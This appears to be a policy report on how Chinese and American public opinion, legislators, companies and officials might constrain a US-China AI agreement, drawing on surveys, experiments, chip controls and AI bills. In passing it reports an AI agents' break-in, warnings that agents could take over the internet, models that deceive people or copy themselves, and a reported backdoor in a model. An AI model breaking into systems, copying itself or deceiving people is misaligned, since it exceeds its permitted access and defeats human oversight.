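A Chinese leader does not need voters to approve an AI agreement, but he may still avoid one that makes the Party look weak. How much public opinion limits him depends on what Chinese people think about AI, the United States and compromise between the two countries. Pollsters have often asked about AI and the United States, but rarely about an AI agreement. Chinese polls are also harder to interpret than American ones because speaking openly is risky in China.

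### What surveys in China can measure

The Chinese government restricts what pollsters can ask and when. *Chinese Public Opinion on the East China and South China Seas* (Dobell 2015) reported that censors were holding up the second edition of a survey on China's maritime disputes. Censors could also hold up a question about letting American inspectors into Chinese data centers, which may be one reason nobody appears to have asked it.

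Most recent surveys also reach people online, so they miss many older, rural and less educated citizens. In Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese sample, 46 percent of respondents were in the highest of three education groups and only 15 percent were in the lowest. Pollsters can give more weight to the groups they undercount, but farmers who join online survey panels may think differently from those who don't.

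The larger worry is preference falsification, which means giving an interviewer a safe answer instead of one's real opinion. Researchers try to get around it with a list experiment. They show half of the respondents three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government." If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 2.1, the difference of 0.7 implies that 70 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement, although hardly anyone has revealed their own view. People in the second group do reveal their view if they agree with all four statements or with none, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would either all accept or all reject.

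Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, included four list experiments in an online survey in China. According to Hickel's comparison of such studies, *Support for government in China*, their method put confidence in the national government at 66 percent. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) surveyed about 2,000 people in June 2020 and about 2,000 others that November. When asked directly, 94 percent of the June respondents said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but the list experiments put his support between 65 and 70 percent. Only 8 percent of those who ruled out protest gave fear as the reason when asked directly, whereas the list experiment suggested that nearly 40 percent of all respondents do not protest because they fear repression.

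Other studies have found less concealment. In Hickel's comparison, one list experiment put support for the central government at 77 percent, and an early one lowered the estimate of trust by only 4 points. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers after researchers told them that the Party was connected to the survey. This is limited evidence of honesty, because someone who assumes that the Party can read every online survey would answer cautiously either way. Direct questions probably overstate support for China's leaders, but estimates of how much depend heavily on the method.

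Nobody appears to have run a list experiment on Chinese attitudes toward AI or toward an agreement with the United States. Respondents have less to fear from a question about AI than from one about Xi. But the government promotes AI, regulates it and says that it favors international cooperation, so cautious respondents know which answers are safe.

### Optimism about AI and demand for rules

Chinese people are much more positive about AI than Americans are. *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which 84 percent of Chinese respondents and 38 percent of Americans were excited about AI products and services. It also cites a survey by Edelman, a communications firm, in which 72 percent of Chinese respondents and 32 percent of Americans trusted AI. *Trust in AI far higher in China than West,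 poll shows* (2025) describes another Edelman survey, in which 87 percent of Chinese respondents and 32 percent of Americans did.

*Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey in which 69 percent of Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and suggests that stronger legal safeguards are part of the reason. The government wrote those safeguards, so this explanation suits it, but other surveys suggest that Chinese people do want AI to be regulated. *Public Perception of AI* (Seth, 2024) reports a poll of ten countries from the winter of 2023 to 2024, in which 90 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI needed heavy regulation, the highest share of any country polled. They were also among the most worried about losing their jobs to AI.

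Two years later, Lundgren and Tallberg found the strongest support for regulation in China as well, at 5.59 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.40 in the United States. The difference may mean little, because Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal highly. The surveys do show that people in China can be enthusiastic about AI and still want the state to control it. A Bloomberg comparison, summarized by IT之家, attributed the gap between the two countries partly to whether people expect to share in AI's benefits and whether they think technology companies obey the government. Chinese respondents who favor regulation may therefore want the government to keep supervising companies rather than slow them down.

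The possibility of losing control of AI worries Chinese respondents less than rivalry with the United States does. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) reports on an online survey of 2,000 adults in July and September 2025. Respondents rated 17 possible threats to China from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), including these:

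| Threat to China | Average rating | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 3.60 | 60% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 3.28 | 44% |
| The situation in the Taiwan Strait | 3.23 | 43% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% |
| Climate change | 3.01 | 32% |
| Uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI | 2.86 | 30% |

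Three in ten is a sizable minority, and the ratings for AI are close to the rating for climate change, on which China has made promises. But more people worried about foreigners cutting China off from technology than about AI escaping human control.

The Chinese public seems to have somewhat conflicting views about human control of weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries. Chinese respondents mostly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with an average of 5.49 out of 7. Yet they also tended to approve of a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, with an average of 4.98. The British averages were 6.13 and 3.89. Chinese leaders could therefore promise to keep humans in control of weapons, or decline to, without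 offending most of the public.

### The United States as a threat and a partner

Most Chinese people think the United States is trying to hold their country back. In the Tsinghua survey, 79 percent said Washington's strategy was to contain China's development and rise, while 15 percent said it hoped to cooperate for the prosperity of both countries. Respondents rated the United States 2.38 out of 5 on average, up from 1.85 in 2024, but the comparison is rough because the pollsters had changed the answer options. In its 2024 survey, the Center for International Security and Strategy found that people directed their hostility at the American government, not ordinary Americans.

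Most people in China see the United States as a threat, but most also see common interests that could support cooperation. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu 2026) reports a survey of 2,506 people in China, conducted for the Carter Center and Emory University between October 2025 and January 2026. In the survey, 73 percent saw the United States as a threat to China's national security, but 71 percent thought the two countries had common interests in global security, and 68 percent thought they had common interests in technological innovation. Americans have similarly mixed views of China.

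People in China also care about how the two sides treat each other. When the Tsinghua researchers asked about American tariffs, 85 percent of respondents supported retaliation. The reason people chose most often was safeguarding "national dignity", ahead of protecting Chinese industries or gaining leverage in negotiations. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* similarly describes a public that wants equal treatment and does not expect Beijing to back down. If people judge an AI agreement the same way, they will care less about how much computing power it allows than about whether China has accepted a lower status.

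Only one survey seems to have asked about cooperation with the United States on AI. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two leading universities. About 61 percent disagreed and 26 percent agreed with the statement that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States".

The 61 percent of students who disagreed did not necessarily support cooperation, because a student who thought AI would be dangerous whatever the two governments did should also have disagreed. The question also did not mention any terms, and someone can think cooperation is necessary but reject foreign inspectors. Some students may have hidden their views, since support for cooperation is the official position and they had to give their WeChat IDs to collect a small payment. If as many of them hid their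 views as hid doubts about Xi in the 2020 list experiments, the 61 percent would fall by about 25 percentage points, to about 36 percent. The real effect is probably much smaller, because criticizing Xi is far more dangerous than doubting the value of talks on AI. The same reduction would still leave a majority for government regulation of AI, which 85 percent of the students supported.

The students were less keen on a pause. Forty-three percent opposed halting the development of large AI systems worldwide for at least six months, and 35 percent favored it. Only 17 percent thought AI could threaten the human race. In a separate Chinese survey that Corvino and Li cite, 27 percent supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then a leading American model, but 91 percent wanted mandatory safety and ethics rules for large models used in public-facing services. Many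 of the students will probably become officials, engineers and executives, so their opinions may come to matter out of proportion to their numbers. But AI has changed a great deal since they answered, and their opinions may have changed too.

Respondents to the 2025 Tsinghua survey rated how much room China and the United States had to cooperate in various fields, but they were not asked about AI talks specifically. Trade came first, at 3.31 out of 5, followed by exchanges between people, international security and technological innovation. Global issues such as climate change and public health scored lower. AI safety could fall under international security, technological innovation or global issues, so the ranking does not show how much room respondents would see for cooperation on it.

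### How the public could constrain the Party

Chinese leaders have reason to fear large protests, which can spread and encourage rivals within the Party. In November 2022, people in several cities demonstrated against strict COVID controls, and within weeks the government dropped most of them. The virus was already spreading and the controls were damaging the economy, so the protests may have affected the timing more than the decision. The controls had disrupted daily life for hundreds of millions of people. No AI agreement under discussion would cause comparable disruption, although a long pause that delayed popular products might annoy many users.

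Nationalist criticism is a more likely problem. People who accuse officials of giving in to foreigners can use the Party's own language, which makes them harder to silence than critics who demand elections. China's policy of setting aside maritime disputes to develop resources jointly drew so much nationalist criticism that it became "famously unpopular", a phrase quoted in The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014). Yet in the survey that the article describes, 57 percent of respondents accepted compromise through negotiation and 61 percent accepted arbitration by the United Nations. Only 41 percent said that sending troops should be an option in a crisis over islands that Japan also claims. The loudest voices online can evidently make compromise look less popular than it is. A cautious official may still respond to them, because an online campaign can hurt his career long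 before anyone polls the wider public.

The government can also use public anger as a bargaining tool, as the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued in a 2013 article and a 2014 book. A nationalist protest is risky for the Party because demonstrators may turn on the government, and the longer a protest lasts, the harder it is to stop. Leaders can therefore allow one to show a foreign government that they would find it hard to back down, or prevent one to show that they want room to compromise. In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the authorities let crowds besiege the US embassy in Beijing. In April 2001, after a Chinese pilot died when his fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, the authorities kept protesters off the streets, and the two governments settled the matter within two weeks.

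Weiss's argument depends on foreign officials believing that a protest is dangerous to the Party. Hidden discontent makes this easier to believe, since a crowd that gathers to denounce the United States may include many people with complaints about their own government. A protest that looks staged carries no such risk, so it should not persuade foreign officials.

Displays of public anger may make China's threats more credible without getting Beijing what it wants. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* reports on a survey of foreign policy experts across the Indo-Pacific. They assessed a hypothetical crisis between China and their own country, first without any public campaign and then after Beijing had issued a public threat, led a wave of online outrage and permitted street demonstrations. The campaign made them think China was more likely to use force and less likely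 to back down, but it generally shifted their policy preferences in directions Beijing would not want. These results only partly support Schelling's idea that negotiators get better terms when their hands are tied.

The Chinese public is unlikely to protest over rules for testing AI models. An American negotiator is more likely to hear a Chinese official say that the public would never accept inspectors. One way to check that claim is to see whether censors are leaving angry posts about the talks online. If they delete the posts, the leadership probably wants to keep its options open.

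### Experiments on threats and backing down

Weeks argued that powerful officials can punish an authoritarian leader who backs down. Survey experiments in China have tested whether ordinary citizens would at least disapprove of such a leader. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) ran two experiments on territorial and maritime disputes. One used an invented crisis, and the other reminded some respondents of recent events. They found that people disapproved more of inaction when the government had first explicitly threatened to use force. This resembles the audience costs that researchers have measured among Americans.

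The same experiments show how a government can avoid the penalty. Respondents approved of bluster, meaning threats so vague that no one could later say the government had failed to carry them out. They also reacted better to restraint when the government presented it as a step towards future success. China's conduct in real disputes looks similar. Tønnesson (2023), in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, argues that over three decades China has tended to back down when it risked a major conflict, while keeping up its heavy rhetoric. American officials should therefore not read too much into harsh Chinese statements during AI talks, since the statements may make it possible for Beijing to compromise without losing support at home.

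In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) tested ways for Chinese leaders to make a retreat more acceptable. Their 2015 survey experiment in China described a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Approval of the leader rose when the leader turned to economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation, cited the damage that war would do to the country's development, or accepted mediation by the United Nations. Backing down in the face of American military threats did not raise approval. According to Quek and Johnston, such threats may even make the public more hostile and prevent a crisis from calming down.

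For an AI agreement, this suggests that the reason Beijing gives for a concession could matter as much as its size. Chinese leaders could say that testing protects the country's development, or that a limit follows from the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in 2023. A role for the United Nations would probably also help. An American threat to tighten chip controls unless China signed might improve the terms on paper but make them harder to defend in China. This is only an analogy, since tariffs and export controls may not provoke people as military threats do, but the strong support for retaliating against tariffs suggests that economic pressure also offends national pride.

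Preference falsification distorts these experiments less than ordinary polls. If everyone overstates their approval by the same amount, the difference between two randomly assigned groups remains correct. But people who strongly disapprove of a retreat may be the most afraid to say so, in which case the real penalty for backing down could be larger than the experiments suggest. The experiments also concern islands and military crises, where the public already has a side. Most people have no comparable feelings about a cap on computing power, though that could change if someone presented the cap as a humiliation.

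The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members*, a page of research summaries, describes experiments in China and the United States which found that both publics are prone to the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look threatening to the other. Asking people to imagine the other side's point of view sometimes made matters worse, when they felt that their identity or goals were under threat. Asking the Chinese public to consider an AI agreement from the American point of view could therefore fail with the people who most distrust Washington.

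### Does the government create the opinion it cites?

Surveys of Beijing residents between 1998 and 2015 do not show popular nationalism rising. Johnston has used them to challenge the view of many foreign observers that rising nationalism is pushing Chinese leaders into a tougher foreign policy. The surveys covered a single city, so they cannot rule out an increase elsewhere or since 2015. But they suggest that louder nationalism on the internet is poor evidence of a more nationalist public.

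Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that Beijing often says popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, even though the Party has extensive means of controlling opinion. If leaders can reduce public anger whenever they like, it limits them very little, and citing it is mainly a negotiating tactic.

An experiment in the Tsinghua survey shows that news can easily change attitudes, at least for a few minutes. People who read nothing beforehand rated the United States 41 out of 100, compared with 35 for those who first read negative news reports, 48 for those who read positive ones, and 50 for those who read neutral ones. Neutral reports raised ratings as much as positive ones did, which suggests that the government would not have to praise Washington to prepare people for an agreement, and that it might be enough to stop attacking it for a while.

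But state influence has limits. Shen and Huang, in *Framing Foreign Aid*, found that new messages about China's foreign aid did not change average support for it, probably because people had already heard official arguments for years. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese nationalism, concludes that citizens still weigh a conflict for themselves and may lose enthusiasm for hawkish policies. That would make it easier for leaders to compromise.

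Propaganda can also lose its force when the government's new arguments contradict its old ones. *Twisted Tongue* argues this from a survey experiment in December 2022, when Beijing was abandoning the COVID controls it had long defended. An AI agreement with intrusive terms could create the same problem, because people who have heard for years that the United States wants to contain China might doubt that American inspectors are good for the country.

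Public opinion that the government created can still constrain it later. Dobell called China's campaign to teach citizens about past humiliation by foreign powers a possible "double-edged sword", because people may interpret future events in that light whether or not official media want them to. Beijing can change public opinion, but doing so takes time and preparation, which a surprise deal at a summit would not allow.

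### Which terms the public would resist

Chinese public opinion would probably prevent few AI agreements that the leadership would otherwise accept. Nothing in the surveys suggests that people would object to a US-China channel for discussing AI incidents. Domestic safety tests should be popular because most people want the state to supervise AI. Comparing test methods with American researchers fits the widespread belief that the two countries share interests in technology. But the public would not force the government to do either, since few people seem very worried about losing control of AI.

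Foreign inspection is the term most likely to provoke public opposition. It would bring representatives of a government that most people see as hostile into places that matter for China's economy and security, and online critics could easily call it a surrender of sovereignty. People who care about equal treatment should find inspections easier to accept if Chinese inspectors visited American data centers on the same terms. Inspectors from an international body might be easier still to accept, given how respondents reacted to arbitration and mediation by the United Nations. However, Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese respondents preferred national AI rules to international ones, and people who accept an international mediator in a dispute may still object to international inspectors in a data center.

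Unequal limits would also be harder to justify to the Chinese public. A cap that preserved the American lead in computing power would confirm what 79 percent already believe about Washington's intentions. A pause would require people who like AI and expect to benefit from it to wait because of a danger that most of them do not take very seriously. Xi could probably still get the public to tolerate a pause if he wanted one, especially if American companies visibly stopped at the same time.

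Trading safety commitments for looser chip controls could be popular in China, since 44 percent of people in the Tsinghua survey rated technological blockade as a high threat. Beijing could present the deal as the end of an unfair restriction and say little about what it had promised in return. Public opinion therefore gives Chinese negotiators another reason to seek this trade, which American opinion makes difficult.

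Beijing can keep technical details out of the news, but it cannot stop the White House from presenting the deal to Americans as a Chinese concession. Chinese censors could block some of these reports, but probably not all. The experiments suggest that giving way to American threats is the one justification that does not help a Chinese leader at home. The same terms would be safer for Xi if both governments announced them as mutual obligations and neither claimed victory.

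## Legislators, companies and officials in both countries

The public in each country would probably accept more than the two governments have agreed to so far, so the tighter limit may come from people with direct influence, such as the legislators who would have to approve a binding agreement, the companies it would restrict and the officials who would carry it out.

### Congress and the chip controls

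Congress has passed no major law on the dangers of advanced AI, but it is close to writing stricter chip controls on China into law. In July 2026 lawmakers added three such measures to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The most important, the AI Overwatch Act championed by Republican senator Jim Banks, would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. Those chips are one generation ahead of the H200, which Washington allows into China case by case.

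On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the measures to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so measures attached to one have a good chance of becoming law. But The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still seeking Donald Trump's approval.

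Both parties support the controls. Three Democratic senators, including Senate leader Chuck Schumer, held a news conference during Xi Jinping's September visit to pressure Trump (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Many Republicans then signaled support for tighter rules, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified on December 3, Banks called it the most bipartisan hearing he had ever taken part in (IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

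A president can now loosen chip controls without asking Congress. If the Overwatch Act passes, a president who wanted to trade Blackwell chips for Chinese safety commitments while the ban lasted would need a new law, which would usually take 60 votes in the Senate. That would rule out this kind of trade, but it might help with other agreements, because American negotiators could truthfully say that they had no advanced chips to offer and the talks could turn to safety. If chips are the main thing Beijing wants, the talks could end instead.

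The Commerce Department has tightened the controls too. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, which let them use the chips without importing them. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

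A rule like this makes it harder to win support for an agreement in Washington because it slows Chinese companies without requiring anything of American ones. A senator who believes the rule works will ask why the United States should accept a limit on itself. A president can withdraw the rule without Congress, though, so it leaves more room for bargaining than a law would.

### The AI bills and the votes for a binding agreement

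A president could not promise verified limits or a pause without legal power over American AI developers. By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would create some of that power, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. Although the proposals are for domestic regulation, they would also affect what a president could offer Beijing.

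| Proposal | What sets it apart | What it might let a president promise |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | To evaluate models and block dangerous ones |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release | To make agreed tests a condition of release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | To slow development and check that companies comply |

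The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a joint slowdown would need. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Democrats won the November elections, but no party has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s, so a treaty would need many votes from both parties. Even an ordinary law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

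The senators who voted for chip controls could still accept an AI agreement, since someone can want to keep chips from China and also want both countries to test their models. A deal that left the controls in place might even attract hawks such as Banks, whose support would reassure other legislators in the way Kreps and colleagues describe. But members of both parties have found it much easier to agree on restraining China than on restraining American companies, and a binding agreement would have to restrain both.

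### Companies and the race with China

American companies use the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia and AMD, which sell the chips, lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the measures in the defense bill (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Some officials had already been making an argument that suits chip makers. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) quotes a White House adviser who defined winning as having as much of the world's AI as possible run on American models and hardware, a definition under which selling chips abroad helps the United States win.

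The AI developer Anthropic takes the opposite position. Testifying for the company, Chhabra (2025) told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has since published two scenarios for 2028 to support its argument that democracies must lead in AI.

Election spending has followed the same argument. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposes AI rules that it thinks would hold back innovation and help China take the lead. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports both AI safeguards and chip controls. Candidates hoping to please either group's donors therefore had reason to talk about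 beating China. Nobody with comparable money had much to gain from advertising in favor of a deal with Beijing.

Within nine hours on September 12, 2026, the leaders of four major AI developers endorsed slower development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay warning that AI agents could take over the internet, perhaps within six months. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with its general direction. OpenAI and Anthropic also committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

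Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as they led authoritarian countries. If American companies were six months ahead, a slowdown that delayed them by nine months would put them three months behind, unless Chinese developers slowed down as well. Amodei wanted to coordinate with authoritarian governments, but he also asked the US government to stop the sale of powerful chips to China and to crack down on China's use of data centers abroad. Tighter controls could lengthen the American lead and so make a longer slowdown safe, but they also give the Chinese government a reason to think that the whole plan is aimed at China.

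Other influential people rejected a slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that it would let adversaries catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China.

The executives' statements weaken the assumption that AI companies would all fight a limit, and a president could quote them to nervous investors and senators. But Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, and none of the four had accepted a cap that Chinese inspectors could check. Berkowitz suggests that volunteering to slow down may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with harsher terms. If that was the motive, the companies' support could fade once the threat of regulation passed.

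### Who has a say in Beijing

Xi and the other top Party leaders would decide on any important agreement, but they need other bodies to negotiate and carry it out. The foreign ministry manages relations with Washington but has no direct control over AI companies or weapons. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, supervises the assessments that chatbots must pass. As Sheehan explains, experts from companies, universities and the government write the technical standards.

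Shared safety tests would therefore fit into a system that China already has, but the two countries define safety somewhat differently. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote Chinese security requirements from 2024 that told companies to be careful with models able to deceive people or copy themselves. The same document treated content that could undermine the socialist system as a main security risk. An American official who agreed to shared tests would want them to exclude that risk.

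The security services and the armed forces have more to lose, because inspectors in a data center could learn about much more than the training of one model. Distrust of American AI is already affecting business in China. Alibaba banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Werbach expects neither country to give up AI that can find unknown software flaws for cyberattacks, since each wants that ability.

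Probably none of these bodies could stop Xi. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, one of the two vice chairmen of the commission that commands the armed forces. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced an investigation of the other, Zhang Youxia. A leader who can remove both men could probably make the military accept limits on AI. By Weeks's reasoning, such power also makes Xi's promises less reliable, because few people around him could punish him for breaking one. Chinese agencies may have more influence over what Xi hears about AI and how thoroughly officials carry out an agreement. Foreigners can see little of either.

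### Chinese experts and the suspicion of containment

Some prominent Chinese scientists have warned about extreme risks from AI for years. In statements that Wasil and Durgin collected, Peking University computer scientists wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology. These statements show that concern about such risks is respectable in China, but not how common it is, because Wasil and Durgin looked only for people who acknowledged the risks.

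Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues that the two countries should cooperate, starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons used by terrorists and criminals, which threaten both governments. She also proposes emergency contact points, so that neither side mistakes an AI failure for an attack. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before talks, and criticizes Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda.

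Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political. In both countries, she writes, companies and universities know the most about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to act. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes how this works in practice. A dialogue between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has held 12 rounds since 2019 and produced a shared glossary of AI terms. But the Americans who attend such meetings seldom brief Congress, which hears mostly from think tanks concerned with security competition. Chinese institutes are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes it harder for foreigners to tell whether a Chinese researcher is giving a personal or an official view.

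Chinese advocates of cooperation also face the suspicion that American talk of safety is a way of holding China back. Amodei's essay gave that suspicion plenty of support. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes how China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, and Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry objected too. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Global Times, a Party newspaper, cited Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China and keep their technological dominance.

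The Global Times has political reasons to print that view, but the view has some basis in fact. Amodei did ask for measures to weaken Chinese developers, and the Americans who opposed a slowdown did so to stay ahead of China. Xiao makes a milder version of the complaint in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), arguing that treating China only as a rival may unite Americans but leaves less room to work on shared dangers.

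The suspicion probably does most harm to proposals for a slowdown. Xiao reports that the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, both leading Chinese developers, now speak publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment. But Berkowitz found no moment in China comparable to that of the American executives. A Chinese executive who called for a slowdown would risk seeming to endorse an American plan that included cutting off China's chips.

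### How different are elites from the public?

Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) found that elites, such as politicians and experts, usually differ only slightly from the public in how they think about foreign policy, though people often assume the differences are large. Kertzer gathered 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on elites and on ordinary people. He compared how strongly the two groups responded to each of 162 treatments, meaning whatever the researchers varied, such as one detail of a story. The groups reacted differently to 39 of the treatments, or to 19 after correcting for differences that would appear by chance in so many comparisons.

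Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the general result but found that most of the treatments had little detectable effect on anyone. Two groups that both ignore a treatment will appear to agree. Elites and the public reacted differently to 43 percent of the 28 treatments that clearly affected the public, and to 63 percent of the 30 that clearly affected elites. These percentages may overstate the gap, because selecting the largest effects in one group also selects some that were large by chance. The experiments are still less reassuring than the figure of 19 out of 162 suggests.

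Kertzer also compared the opinions of 5,741 foreign policy elites and 20,479 members of the American public, using surveys from 1975 to 2018. He measured how closely elite support for different policies matched public support, with 1 being a perfect match. The figure ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographics, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from demographic differences between elites and the public rather than from anything elites learn in office.

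That adjustment explains the gap but does not remove it, because the senators who vote on an AI agreement will still differ from the public. The measure also shows only whether the policies that are more popular with one group are also more popular with the other. If elites were 20 points less favorable than the public to every policy, the match would still be perfect.

Elites and the public have rarely been asked the same questions about AI. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 56 percent of American AI experts but only 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. Yet 56 percent of the experts and 58 percent of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The experts' optimism evidently did not make them oppose regulation. In Lundgren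 and Tallberg's survey, wealthy and educated respondents cared less about safety than other respondents did, but they too preferred it to innovation.

Congress and the public both lean toward restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. In a Reagan Institute survey described by IANS, 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced chips and 36 percent opposed them. Congressional leaders seem more united on this than the public. But the public has gone further than Congress on slowing AI down. One reason may be that competition with China is, as Jones reports, one of the main drivers of national AI policy. These comparisons are loose because nobody has asked members of Congress the same questions.

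Elites also misjudge what the public thinks. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys from 2004 to 2024 of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites guessed how many Americans held various opinions, and on 23 of 24 questions their average guess was wrong. They consistently overestimated how inward-looking the public was, including on whether the United States should take part in the Kyoto climate agreement. Even elites who favored international engagement underestimated how many Americans agreed with them.

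An official who misjudges the public in the same way might drop an AI agreement that most voters would have accepted. But none of the questions was about an agreement with a rival, and officials may judge hostility to China more accurately than support for trade or the United Nations. A Republican senator may also have good reason to worry more about primary voters than about the average American.

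### Do leaders follow opinion or create it?

Most people pay little attention to foreign policy, which the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders considers rational for busy people. On an unfamiliar subject, they may rely on an elite cue, a signal from a politician or expert they trust. *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* notes that people sometimes form their own opinions but often defer to experts. If they do the same with AI, public opinion partly results from what leaders have already decided.

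Party leaders' positions could greatly change public support for an agreement. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 percent of voters firmly support a cap on computing power and 20 percent firmly oppose it. The other 50 percent, split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, follow their party's leaders. If both parties' leaders endorse the cap, 80 percent of voters support it. If only one party's leaders do, 55 percent support it, and if neither's do, 30 percent. A poll taken before the leaders state their positions cannot show which of these will happen.

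The public may have supplied the pressure for an AI slowdown in September 2026, but events and industry insiders seem to have triggered it. Most Americans already wanted AI to slow down when members of Congress, with elections less than two months away, begged Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with it. The executives called for a slowdown at almost the same time. Sacks suspected them of an "election-season psyop", which would make sense only if voters' opinions mattered. But public concern doesn't explain the timing, because Americans had worried about AI for years, while the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July and the warnings from inside the industry were new. The pressure was also for action at home, with no obvious demand for talks with Beijing.

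The argument that elites lead public opinion is that politicians initiated the policies. Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue without any visible public campaign for one, and lawmakers drafted the chip measures months before the Reagan Institute published its poll. When Banks later cited the poll to promote the measures, he said that over 60 percent of Americans did not want to send China the highest-end chips. In the question about limiting sales, 57 percent supported limits. The larger figure, 64 percent, came from a broader question about what chip policy should prioritize. Still, the continued wariness of China among Trump's strongest supporters suggests that voters do not simply copy their leaders.

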